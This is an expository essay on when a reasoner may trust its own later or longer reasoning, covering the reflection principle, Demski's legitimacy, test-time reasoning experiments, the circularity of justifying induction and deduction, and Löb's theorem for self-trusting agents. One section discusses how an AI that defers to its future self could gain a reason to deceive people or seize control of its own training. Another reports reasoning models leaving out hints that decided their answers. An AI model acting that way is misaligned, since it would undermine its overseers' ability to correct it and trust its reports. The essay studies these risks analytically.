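Van Fraassen argued in 1984 that she must. He supported his reflection principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together are sure to lose her money. The user whose 0.9s come true 30 per cent of the time is vulnerable to one. Today she would sell a bookmaker, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if *X* is true, with the sale cancelled unless she ends at 0.9. If she does end there, she will buy the ticket back for 90 cents and lose 60 cents whether or not *X* is true. The bookmaker also bets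 her 30 cents, at even odds, that she won't end at 0.9. He then makes 30 cents whether or not she does.

Yet following the principle can lead to badly wrong beliefs. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one, a drug makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows he will take it has no reason to believe now that he can fly. In another, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget tonight's dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. While he is eating it, he shouldn't lower his probability that he is having spaghetti tonight to 10 per cent. In a third, a magician, Persi, is so persuasive that his listener will be certain of whatever he reports about a coin toss, although she now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is guessing.

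According to *Diachronic Dutch Books*, many of these examples need adjusting before they work against the principle, but a person can violate it without being incoherent. Van Fraassen (1995) compares most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. He answers the critics with a more general account of opinion and an argument that no longer relies on Dutch books.

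Briggs keeps the principle for people who are certain that they will update by Bayes's rule on true evidence. Hardly anyone is certain of that, so Briggs adds a version with a correction:

P(X | "my later probability is r") = r − D

Here *D* is the amount by which she expects *r* to overstate what her evidence will support. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly, so her probability for heads should be 0.95. She will later be certain of heads, so *D* is 0.05. For the user whose 0.9 predictions come true 30 per cent of the time, *D* is 0.6. With the flying drug, *D* is large enough to cancel the effect of the prediction, so the man's belief about flying doesn't change.

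The corrected formula follows from the laws of probability alone. Like Bayes's theorem, it is useful because it breaks a hard question into easier ones. *D* can also be near zero for a bad reason, namely ignorance. Someone who expects to misjudge evidence badly, but has no idea in which direction, will still obey van Fraassen's principle.

Briggs thinks the Dutch book exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence. The user who sells at 30 cents, knowing that she may buy back at 90, suspects that she is about to reason badly, which is unfortunate for her but may be true.

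In one of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe, and she expects to come out 90 per cent sure that God exists. She should raise her probability now if the course would teach her to notice evidence she had been missing, but not if it would ruin her standards. Briggs's formula gives the right answer in either case, but only after the agnostic has decided which kind of education it is.

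Pure thought raises a similar difficulty. Briggs's test is whether a person will respond correctly to new evidence, and an hour of thought provides no new evidence. Someone who followed Bayes's rule perfectly would not change her mind during that hour, so by this test every change would be a fault, including the user's when she found that 17 divides 323. The user needs another standard for a good change of mind, or evidence of how her earlier hours of thought turned out.

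### Letting the later self decide

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, begin with decisions instead of probabilities. On their account, to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision at all, that the expert's probabilities settle it instead of one's own. The goals remain one's own throughout. They call the matching condition on beliefs total trust. Writing E for the person's own expected value, it is

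E(V | "the expert's estimate of V is at least t") ≥ t

for every quantity *V* and every number *t*. If *V* is the return on an investment, for example, she must expect at least $100 when she supposes only that the expert expects at least $100.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she never expects to do better by deciding for herself. An example illustrates half of the proof. Suppose the expert gives estimates in whole dollars, and she thinks that investments it values at $100 or more return only $90 on average. If the expert chooses for her between an investment and a sure $99.99, it will take the investment whenever its estimate is $100 or more. She expects to lose about $10 each time, so she would rather take the sure money herself.

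The requirement is demanding because it covers every decision. Suppose that only 60 per cent of the claims to which the user finally assigns 0.9 are true. Thinking first still gains her 10 cents on the even bet. But if the bet wins $1 and loses $4, she would decline it now and accept it at 0.9. The bets she accepts would lose $1 on average, so the hour's thought would cost her 50 cents. She can therefore sensibly trust her longer thought for the even bet but not for the second bet.

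Dorst had conjectured that trusting an expert about every claim, including claims conditional on other claims, would be enough. A computer search found a counterexample in which a person assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent to three possibilities. A bet wins 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so she expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. She trusts the expert about every claim, yet the expert would accept the bet whatever probabilities the expert turned out to have. To rule this out, she must also trust the expert's estimates of quantities such as winnings.

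Unlike van Fraassen's principle, total trust also covers experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose either *a* or *b* is true, and the user gives each a 50 per cent chance. She knows that the expert will give *a* a 90 per cent chance if *a* is true, and *b* an 80 per cent chance if *b* is true. If she hears that it gives *a* 90 per cent, she can't adopt that number, because she then knows that *a* is true. But she should let the expert decide, since it will be closer to the truth than she is either way. People who have thought about something for a long time are often like this expert, better informed than they were but still unsure how well they have reasoned.

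If an expert is certain of its own opinions and a person trusts it about everything, total trust reduces to the reflection principle. Trust on a limited subject can be weaker. In *Local Trust*, a weather forecaster, Alice, gives a 75 per cent chance of rain, and our best estimate after hearing her is 70 per cent. We would rather act on her forecast than on our earlier opinion, but combining the two is better still.

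### What would make longer thought deserve trust

The user still can't tell from this whether her next hour of thought will resemble a good education or the flying drug. Demski tries to describe the difference, starting from radical probabilism, Jeffrey's theory that beliefs can change reasonably without the reasoner learning any definite fact. In his reading, such a reasoner has an idea of a virtuous epistemic process, a good way for beliefs to change. She is willing to believe what that process will produce, but not whatever she happens to believe next. When a reader asked how this follows from the theory's axioms, Demski conceded that it doesn't, and called it the sensible way to interpret them. The axioms therefore let someone count almost anything as virtuous.

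*Legitimate Deliberation* develops this idea and calls it legitimacy. People can endorse reasoning that they shouldn't, so Demski warns against building an AI to produce whatever they would most endorse. Such an AI would probably produce arguments that exploit flaws in their judgement. He suggests treating endorsement as an imperfect sign of legitimacy and not maximizing it.

His list of possible marks of legitimate reasoning has nearly 60 entries. Many concern the reasoning's assumptions, which should be few, simple, widely accepted and fruitful. Others come from statistics, such as a low rate of false positives. Some are social, such as whether the people concerned have had a chance to object and haven't. According to the entries on deliberation, a person should consider many hypotheses, treat them fairly, and use a style of argument that is hard to bend towards a conclusion she wants.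 If she can't avoid arguing for a side, she should argue as hard for the other. The entries on track record include a method's past success and a model's resemblance to earlier successful ones.

Demski does not rank deliberation against track record. In the essay, self-improvement is how people and AI systems would gradually learn what legitimacy is. Demski's list of what makes reasoning legitimate doesn't include the length of the thinking, and the closest item is that the reasoner tried hard to find the truth. One reply proposes adding that reasoning becomes more legitimate the more of it there is. This can't be right as a general rule, because another hour of motivated thinking may only make someone surer of what she wanted to believe. More steps help if the steps are good, and most of Demski's list is about what makes them good.

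### An AI that trusts its later self

*Legitimate Deliberation* also sketches how an AI might use the idea. Demski first imagines an AI that obeys the reflection principle completely. Its present beliefs always match what it expects to believe later, whether through more reasoning or through retraining by its developers. If it can predict the retraining, it already acts the way people will later decide it should have acted. For example, if people will predictably judge on Wednesday that it should have shut itself down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday.

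But the same AI would have a reason to deceive people. If it could trick them into training it to approve of the trick, its later self would approve, so it would approve now. This is the same mistake as treating a drug that makes a man believe he can fly as evidence that he can.

Demski therefore wants an AI to endorse its later beliefs only to the extent that it expects to reach them legitimately. It would give no weight to approval won by manipulating people or seizing control of its own training, so it would see nothing to gain from doing either. People would first teach the AI what legitimate reasoning looks like, and the AI would try to reason that way at every step and help them improve the teaching.

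The plan is safe only if mistakes shrink from one round to the next. Demski says an argument that they do needs a measure of how close a system is to legitimacy, chosen so that being close enough is never disastrous. He doesn't have such a measure, and he points out that a system that avoids all but a few ways of manipulating people could still be catastrophic. He calls the proposal tentative and incomplete.

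According to another reply, a system that thinks long enough may work out what a hostile agent would say to persuade it, and be persuaded. The proposed safeguard is to let one part of the system explore such arguments while keeping them away from the parts they might influence. On this view, anyone relying on a long deliberation has to check what the system was exposed to as well as whether each step was valid.

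### Deliberations that end in different places

Demski offers legitimacy as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Both proposals seem to depend on long thought leading to a definite result. Joe Carlsmith questions this in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), which examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. There are many ways to idealise a person, and he sees no reason to expect all the idealised versions to have the same values. If they don't, she has to use her current values to choose between them.

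One reply to Demski applies the same worry to legitimacy. People hold conflicting standards for how to settle conflicts, so different ways of applying those standards could lead to end points that each side would reject. The reply concludes that we should stop demanding guarantees and instead make a series of choices that each look legitimate at the time.

How much this matters depends on whether the question has a right answer. Suppose the user thinks through many factual claims twice, from scratch and by different routes, and always ends at a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If both routes are calibrated, each favors the wrong answer on one claim in ten. They disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most one claim in five. If they disagree more often than that, at least one is miscalibrated, and the user can learn this without knowing any of the answers. Agreement is weaker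 evidence of calibration, since both routes may share a mistake.

A question of values may have no right answer. Two copies of the same person might read the same books in opposite orders and come to opposite views about how much animals matter, and it may be that neither is wrong. Demski's list could rule out a route that involved deception or drugs, but it may well allow several others. Carlsmith's objection is then hard to avoid, because thinking for longer doesn't give the person a single opinion to endorse.

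A second worry, which seems mistaken for factual questions, is that "legitimate" only renames what we already accept, since people wrote the list by looking at what they accept. European courts accepted confessions under torture as proof for centuries. Critics objected that innocent people will confess to stop the pain, and this objection made sense before most people agreed with it. The objection was about whether the method led to the truth, and Demski has elsewhere described legitimate reasoning as reasoning with a reliable tendency towards the truth. The list then gives hints about which methods have that tendency, and someone could in principle check each hint against results.

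That defence is not available when there is no fact to aim at. Demski says he means something more universal than each person's own standard, but grants that people's views on this will depend on whether they think morality is objective. Someone who thinks it isn't can fairly reply that, on questions of value, calling a deliberation legitimate adds little to saying you accept it.

### What longer reasoning does for language models

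Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This is deliberation in the sense used here, as long as the model doesn't look anything up. Researchers can vary the length of the reasoning and score the answers.

Longer reasoning often comes with large gains in accuracy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by rewarding correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. During training, its reasoning grew much longer and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But training also changed the model itself, so the higher score can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone.

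Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). When their model was about to stop reasoning, they could add the word "Wait" instead, which often led it to check its work. This raised its score on AIME, a 30-problem competition, from 50 to 57 per cent, or about two more problems solved. Forcing the model to continue too many times tended to send it into loops.

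*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested similar prompts on several models and found that accuracy rose at first and then fell. Using the same amount of computing to make several separate attempts and take the most common answer was up to 20 per cent more accurate than extending one attempt. *Don't Overthink It* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) found that, among attempts at the same question, the shortest was up to 34.5 per cent more accurate than the longest. This doesn't prove that length causes mistakes, because a model that has already made a mistake may take longer to finish.

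Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). In one question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to be distracted by the probability and get it wrong as they reasoned longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They began with the sensible assumption that hours of study matter most, but with longer reasoning they relied more on features such as sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Showing them a few examples with the right grades largely corrected the error.

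A model's confidence matters as much as its accuracy to someone deciding whether to endorse its conclusions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth found the opposite effect in *Don't Think Twice!* (2025), when they asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. The reasoning models they tested were right 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent for a system that could search for the relevant evidence.

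These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what information the models lacked. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, but nobody can deduce how confident climate scientists are just by thinking about it. A model that keeps reasoning about the second kind of question can only elaborate on what it already has, and it may treat the elaboration as further evidence.

Each of these experiments needed an answer key, so none directly measures deliberation on questions that nobody can check. They suggest that feedback mattered even where the model received none at the time. R1-Zero learned to reason at length on problems with known answers, and a few known grades were enough to undo the harm in the grades task. A user needs some argument that an uncheckable question resembles those on which the model learned to reason well before relying on longer reasoning about it.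 The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle distractions better.

A user without an answer key can still detect some of a model's errors by running it repeatedly. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into a part that stayed the same in every run and a part that varied. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share that varied. Varying errors show up as disagreement between runs, and a majority vote can remove many of them. Repeated runs don't reveal an error that recurs every time, because the answers all agree.

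She could also read the reasoning and look for Demski's marks of legitimacy, but the text may leave out what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In most of those cases, a reader checking whether the model had reached its answer by argument would have seen an argument with no mention of the hint.

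## Can a reasoner justify its own way of reasoning?

A user who looks for signs of legitimacy in a model's reasoning relies on her own judgement. If she then asks whether her judgement is reliable, she has to use that same judgement to answer. Philosophers have found this kind of circularity both in trust based on track records and in trust based on reasons. Logicians have studied a precise version, in which a proof system would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

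### Using the past to justify relying on the past

Hume asked why past success is a guide to the future. If the user answers that it always has been, she is again inferring the future from the past. Philosophers call inference from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. Huber's *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* sets out a modern version of Hume's argument that we can't justify induction.

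Justifying induction would take an argument from what we already know to the conclusion that induction usually leads from truths to truths. No deductively valid argument can establish this, because the conclusion is partly about cases that our information doesn't settle. An inductive argument could reach the conclusion, but would support it only if induction worked. Several principles of induction that justified one another would still form a circle, unless there were infinitely many of them. Schurz avoids the circle by claiming only that meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method.

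A record alone doesn't determine what to predict. Suppose, in an example from Yudkowsky, that a woman draws nine balls from an urn and three are red. Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 4 in 11 chance of being red. But if she knows the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones, the chance is 7 in 11, because seven of the remaining 11 are red. Yudkowsky also imagines reasoners who treat the whole world like an urn that is running out, and expect that whatever has happened often will stop. Their predictions keep failing. If someone points this out, they can reply that a method that has always failed is due to succeed.

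The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a less obvious kind of circular reasoning. A driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is accurate, each of her beliefs about the tank counts as knowledge under this theory, yet she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge's accuracy.

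Her mistake is using a test that the gauge would pass whatever it read. A gauge stuck at "full" would have had the same perfect record. The 3/*n* rule requires the right answers to come from a source other than the gauge, so it doesn't apply to this record. The user would make the same mistake if she checked her factoring program by running it again.

### Using deduction to justify deduction

*The Justification of Deduction* (Haack, 1976) argues that deduction faces a problem analogous to Hume's problem of induction, although philosophers often treated deduction as safe from it. A deductive argument for deduction would be circular, and an inductive one seems too weak because it would show only that deduction usually works.

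*Modus ponens* is the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. Its standard justification uses a truth table, which lists when a compound sentence is true. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if A and "if A then B" are both true, B is true. But when we suppose that both are true and conclude that B is true, we are inferring the second part of that conditional from the conditional and its first part, which is modus ponens. Philosophers call an argument rule-circular when it uses the rule it is meant to justify, even though its conclusion is not among its premises.

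Haack objected that a similar argument supports an invalid rule, which she called *modus morons*. It infers A from "if A then B" and B. For example, the rule would let us infer that 6 is divisible by 4, because any number divisible by 4 is even and 6 is even. The argument for the rule goes as follows.

1. Suppose that "if A then B" is true and that B is true.
2. Since B is true, this is true as well: if "if A then B" is true, then B is true.
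3. By the truth table, if A is true, then line 2 holds.
4. So A is true.

The argument's last step uses modus morons, which infers the first part of a conditional from the conditional and its second part. Anyone who already reasons this way will find the argument as convincing as we find the one for modus ponens.

*Deviant Rules* (Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues, 2016) answers that modus ponens and modus morons differ in other ways. We may assert "if A then B" once we have derived B from the assumption A. Modus ponens lets us infer B from A, which is exactly what that derivation justifies. Modus morons lets us infer A from B, which the derivation does not justify, and this would let us prove any claim. For example, we can derive 0 = 0 from any assumption, so we may assert "if the moon is made of cheese, then 0 = 0". Since 0 = 0 is true, modus morons then lets us conclude that the moon is made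 of cheese.

In her response, *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack (2016) agreed that modus morons would wreck any system of logic, and said she had never thought it a good rule. The tests that Bloch and colleagues use do distinguish the rules, but the circular argument alone doesn't, and applying the tests requires ordinary reasoning. Someone who used modus morons could "prove" that it passes the tests, because he could use it to prove anything.

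### What the replies give up

Some philosophers accept the circularity but deny that it does harm. Paul Boghossian holds that the basic rules for a word such as "if" fix its meaning, so a thinker may use them without first knowing that they preserve truth. Bloch and colleagues endorse this view. Neil Tennant agrees, and thinks such rules are no worse off for having only rule-circular justifications. Accepting this view means giving up on persuading anyone who rejects the rules. The view also needs some restriction on which rules can fix a meaning. Without one, we could use the rules for "tonk", a connective Arthur Prior invented, to go from A to "A tonk B" and from "A tonk B" to B, and so from any claim to any other.

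In the 1980s, William Alston defended circular arguments that use a source's track record to show that it is reliable. He argued that a person can learn from her senses without first having shown that they are reliable, and can then use what she has learned to argue that they are. If her senses are in fact reliable, the argument can justify its conclusion. But because the argument's success depends on the fact in question, it can't help someone who wants to find out whether a source is reliable. Alston accepted that a crystal-ball gazer could support crystal-ball gazing with an argument of the same form.

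Huber tries to justify induction by deduction and deduction by induction. One inductive rule is to infer that all Fs are G until a counterexample turns up. If all Fs are G, someone following the rule never abandons that conclusion. If some F is not G, and every fact eventually comes to light, they eventually drop the conclusion for good. This proves deductively that the rule leads to the right answer in the end. To justify deduction, Huber reasons by induction that since every valid inference anyone has been able to check had either a false premise or a true conclusion, they all do. Huber argues that this answers the charge that an inductive justification of deduction is too weak, since the conclusion covers every valid inference, not just most.

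Both results fall somewhat short of what Hume and Haack asked for. We can never tell from the proof about induction whether a counterexample is still to come, and the argument about deduction shows that valid inferences do preserve truth, but not that they must. Huber avoids a circle by giving the two methods different goals, but he doesn't claim to have justified them together, and someone who doubted both at once would have no method to start from.

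Martin's *The Epistemology of Logic* (2025) gives logic something like a track record. Martin looks at how logicians defend their theories and finds that they have no direct insight into logical laws. Instead, they judge a theory by its successful predictions, its power to explain, and its fit with other well-supported views. That makes a logic revisable, like a scientific theory. But Martin separates how to justify a theory of logic from when a person may draw a particular inference. A logician also has to draw inferences to work out what a theory predicts, so his account doesn't settle whether her own reasoning is justified.

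Yudkowsky holds that people should examine whether to trust their brains as they would any other question. They can ask how well the brain works on different kinds of problem, and how it came to exist. Natural selection shaped it for survival on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a reason to doubt it. But selection would also have weeded out creatures that expected every pattern to reverse. People have to examine the question with the minds they have now, and they would still be using those minds if they decided to trust a computer program instead.

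Yudkowsky contrasts examining one's own reasoning with trusting a sheet of paper that says "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom weighs 20 grams". The sheet would support any figure equally well, whereas someone examining her own reasoning may find a fault in it and change it. People who lose their religion, for instance, usually begin by noticing, while they still believe, that something doesn't fit. Whether it could reveal a fault is a useful test of a circular justification, and the driver's reliance on her gauge fails it. Yudkowsky concedes that the examination can't start from nothing. A mind with bad enough rules could examine itself thoroughly and approve of what it found.

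He has also tried to state the least a person must assume about induction, which is that its starting probability isn't absurdly small. Suppose she starts with odds of a billion to one against induction and in favour of a rival rule that patterns reverse. Each day the pattern continues, which had a probability of 99 per cent if induction is right and 1 per cent if the rival is. Each day therefore multiplies the odds in favour of induction by 99, and after five days they are more than nine to one.

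Some of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that this fails against a rival that agrees with induction up to a certain date. Suppose someone starts out 99 per cent sure that the sun will rise every day until 2050 and then never again. Before 2050, no sunrise will make her less confident in this view relative to the view that the sun will always rise. Yudkowsky replied that such a person would make few mistakes over a lifetime. But a single mistake can do enough harm to outweigh all the days she was right, as with Demski's dishonest adviser.

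### Proofs about proofs

Mathematicians can ask the same question about a system of proof and get an exact answer. The axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) describe how to count, add and multiply whole numbers. They include a principle of mathematical induction: if a claim is true of 0, and is true of *n* + 1 whenever it is true of *n*, then it is true of every whole number. Despite its name, this principle is deductive.

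A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A computer stores any text as a number, so "*n* encodes a proof of X" is a statement about numbers, and PA can express it. □X means "some number encodes a PA proof of X", or "X is provable" for short. Three facts hold for all statements X and Y, where → means "if … then".

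- **Checking.** If PA proves X, then PA also proves □X, because it can carry out the calculation that checks the proof.
- **Joining.** PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because we can put a proof of X → Y and a proof of X together and add one line.
- **Checking the checker.** PA proves □X → □□X, because the argument for the first fact can itself be turned into a PA proof.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. For a single statement X, this means □X → X. Someone who trusts PA will presumably accept that for every X, and it looks like a modest thing to prove. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it is not:

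**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

The proof uses a statement L that amounts to "if L is provable, then X". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such statements, using a trick like the one that lets a program print its own source code. PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → X. If PA also proves □X → X, then it proves every line below.

1. L → (□L → X), which is half of the equivalence.
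2. □(L → (□L → X)), by checking line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → X), by joining.
4. □L → (□□L → □X), by joining again.
5. □L → □□L, by checking the checker.
6. □L → □X, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □X → X, which is what we supposed.
8. □L → X, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is what L amounts to.
10. □L, by checking the proof of line 9.
11. X, from lines 8 and 10.

Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone proved in PA only that any PA proof of the conjecture would be correct. By this result, they could then prove the conjecture itself in PA. So PA can prove its own soundness for a statement only when it can already prove the statement.

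Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, follows from Löb's theorem if we let X be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □X → X then means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

The same holds for any stronger system whose proofs a program can check. We can add the consistency of PA as an axiom, but the enlarged system can't prove its own consistency. If we instead add an axiom that the enlarged system, including this very axiom, is consistent, the resulting system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

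### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for a program that builds its own successor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some system *T*, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand control to a faster copy that will follow the same rule and also use *T*.

If the agent could predict everything the copy would do, it could check each action in advance, but then it would hardly need the copy. They therefore require an agent to be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it can't predict. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Similarly, a chess player may be confident that a stronger program will win without knowing which moves it will make. The agent would like to reason as follows.

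1. The copy will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So whatever the copy does will be safe.

Line 2 is the claim that *T* is sound for statements about safety, and the agent needs it for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves line 2 for a given action only if *T* already proves that the action is safe. The agent therefore can't reach line 3, even though it relies on *T* for everything it does. *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle.

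An agent with a stronger system can get past line 2. If its axioms are those of *T* plus the claim that *T* is sound, it can approve a successor that uses *T*. That successor can approve only agents with systems weaker than *T*, so each generation has to be weaker than the one before.

*Working through a small tiling result* gives a simple case in which a program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants it and every later program in the chain to take the chocolate. A program is defined as good if all the programs take the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor when the theory *T* proves that the successor is good.

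This program can't accept a copy of itself. To be good, it must accept only good successors, so to prove the program good, *T* would have to prove that every successor it proves good really is good. Take a successor that always refuses chocolate. *T* can prove that this successor isn't good, so *T* would also have to prove that it never proves the successor good. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem *T* can't do unless it is inconsistent. Yet if *T* is sound, the program is good, and a designer who trusts *T* can see this even though the program can't prove it.

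### Starting with trust to spare

The most direct way around the obstacle is to start with a strong system and give each successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the claim that T₀ is sound, and so on up to T₁₀₀. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈. Each approval is a full proof that the successor is safe. But an agent that replaced itself every hour would run out of theories after about four days, and its last successors could prove less than it could.

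A larger starting number only postpones this, and so does combining all the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one. An agent with the combined system could give its successor any number, but it would have to pick one, and the countdown would start from there.

Herreshoff found an endless chain of systems. System *n* assumes that system *n* + 1 is trustworthy, unless *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and each agent can confirm this for its own *n* by calculation. The agent can then approve a successor that uses system *n* + 1, and its successors can do the same without their systems getting weaker.

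The chain has a different flaw, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agents' goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each agent can prove that its successor will act only in ways that lead to somebody pressing the button, so it can hand over without pressing the button itself. If every agent does this, nobody ever presses it, although each agent has proved that somebody will. The systems in the chain can therefore prove false statements, which is a serious problem for an agent whose safety depends on its proofs.

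### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein proposed a way for every generation to use the same system without this flaw. The system has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. Under its weakened rule of trust, if κ is at least 1 and the system proves a claim about κ, then the claim is true of κ − 1. Fallenstein named the method parametric polymorphism, after a feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code handle many types of data.

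The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the world will then stay safe for κ steps. It considers handing over to an exact copy of itself and reasons as follows.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.
2. Otherwise, the handover itself takes one step, and the agent can check that this step is safe.
3. The copy will act only on a proof that the world will stay safe for κ steps from then on.
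4. By the weakened rule, the world will in fact stay safe for κ − 1 steps from then on.
5. Together with the step in line 2, that makes κ steps.

So the agent can approve the copy, and the copy can approve the next one in the same way. No generation discovers that κ has run out, because none knows its value.

A designer can see why the weakened rule is safe. When κ is 0, the rule is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then whatever the system proves about κ is true of 5, so the rule is true when κ is 6. The same step works from any number to the next, so the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, and the designer can conclude that the world will stay safe for any number of steps.

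The agent can't draw that conclusion from its own axioms, since it would then have a proof that they are consistent. Its guarantee instead covers a number of steps it can't name. When a successor proves something for κ, the agent can conclude it only for κ − 1. This loss matters little if the goal is to keep something true from one step to the next, such as never causing an explosion. The approach is a poor fit for goals that don't divide into steps.

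### Proving one case at a time

Löb's theorem concerns the claim that X is true if *some* proof of X exists. For any particular text *t*, however, PA can prove "if *t* is a proof of X, then X". If *t* is a proof of X, then PA proves X by means of *t*, and if it isn't, PA can prove that it isn't. The logician Sergei Artemov has used this difference to argue that PA can establish its own consistency. He first set out his proof in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and presented it as compatible with Gödel's theorem.

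*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024) treats consistency as an endless series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D doesn't end in a contradiction. To prove the series, Artemov requires a *selector*, which is a procedure that takes any D and writes out a proof that D doesn't end in a contradiction, and a *verifier*, which is a single proof that the selector always succeeds.

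A question from Moshe Vardi led to a simple example. The system starts with PA, adds the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on forever. Any derivation D in the full system is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms and belongs to some stage of the construction. The next axiom is that this stage is consistent, so D doesn't end in a contradiction. For each D, this reasoning uses only the system's own axioms, yet by Gödel's theorem the system can't prove the single statement that it is consistent.

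For PA itself, the selector needs a notion of truth. PA can't define truth for all its statements, as Alfred Tarski showed, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. D is finite, so its statements have a highest level of complexity. The selector uses the truth definition for that level to prove that every line of D is true and that 0 = 1 is not, so D can't contain 0 = 1. Artemov shows that PA can verify that this works for every D.

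There is no conflict with Gödel. The verifier establishes

for every D, PA proves that D doesn't end in a contradiction,

while Gödel's theorem is about

for every D, D doesn't end in a contradiction.

To get from one to the other inside PA, we would need to know that what PA proves about these derivations is true, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Gödel's single statement requires more than consistency. PA's axioms also hold in unusual structures that contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. In some of these structures, an extra number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it doesn't correspond to any finite text. PA can't rule out such numbers, and Artemov thinks they are irrelevant to whether PA is consistent. He adds that mathematicians already rely on selector proofs. For example, they show that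 arithmetic proves the law of double negation for every formula by describing how to write a proof for any given formula.

The verified statement is less informative than it sounds, because a much cruder selector also satisfies it. This selector checks whether D ends in 0 = 1. If D doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof that D doesn't end in a contradiction. If D does, it has proved a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the selector extends D into a proof of the same claim. PA can verify that this always succeeds, and the same construction works for any system that contains PA, including inconsistent ones. A verified selector therefore doesn't show whether a system is consistent.

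Artemov relies on the ordinary mathematical argument behind his selector. That argument would fail for an inconsistent system, and he uses its formal version to check that it needs nothing beyond PA's axioms. This is a real result, but the argument will reassure only someone who already accepts those axioms, so it is circular in much the same way as the justification of modus ponens.

Artemov claims that his work also removes perceived barriers to AI that verifies itself. His work doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff stated it. Their agent knows that its copy will have a proof of safety for each action, because the copy acts only on proofs. But the agent can't conclude from the mere existence of a proof that the action is safe. If the copy sent each proof before acting, the agent could check it and accept that action, but it would then have to supervise the copy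 indefinitely.

*Working through a small tiling result* gets further by changing what the agent has to prove. It redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that *T* *proves* to be good in this same sense. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when *T* proves that the successor is good. To accept its own copy, it has to prove that the copy accepts only successors that *T* proves to be good. The copy is designed to do exactly that, so the proof is trivial.

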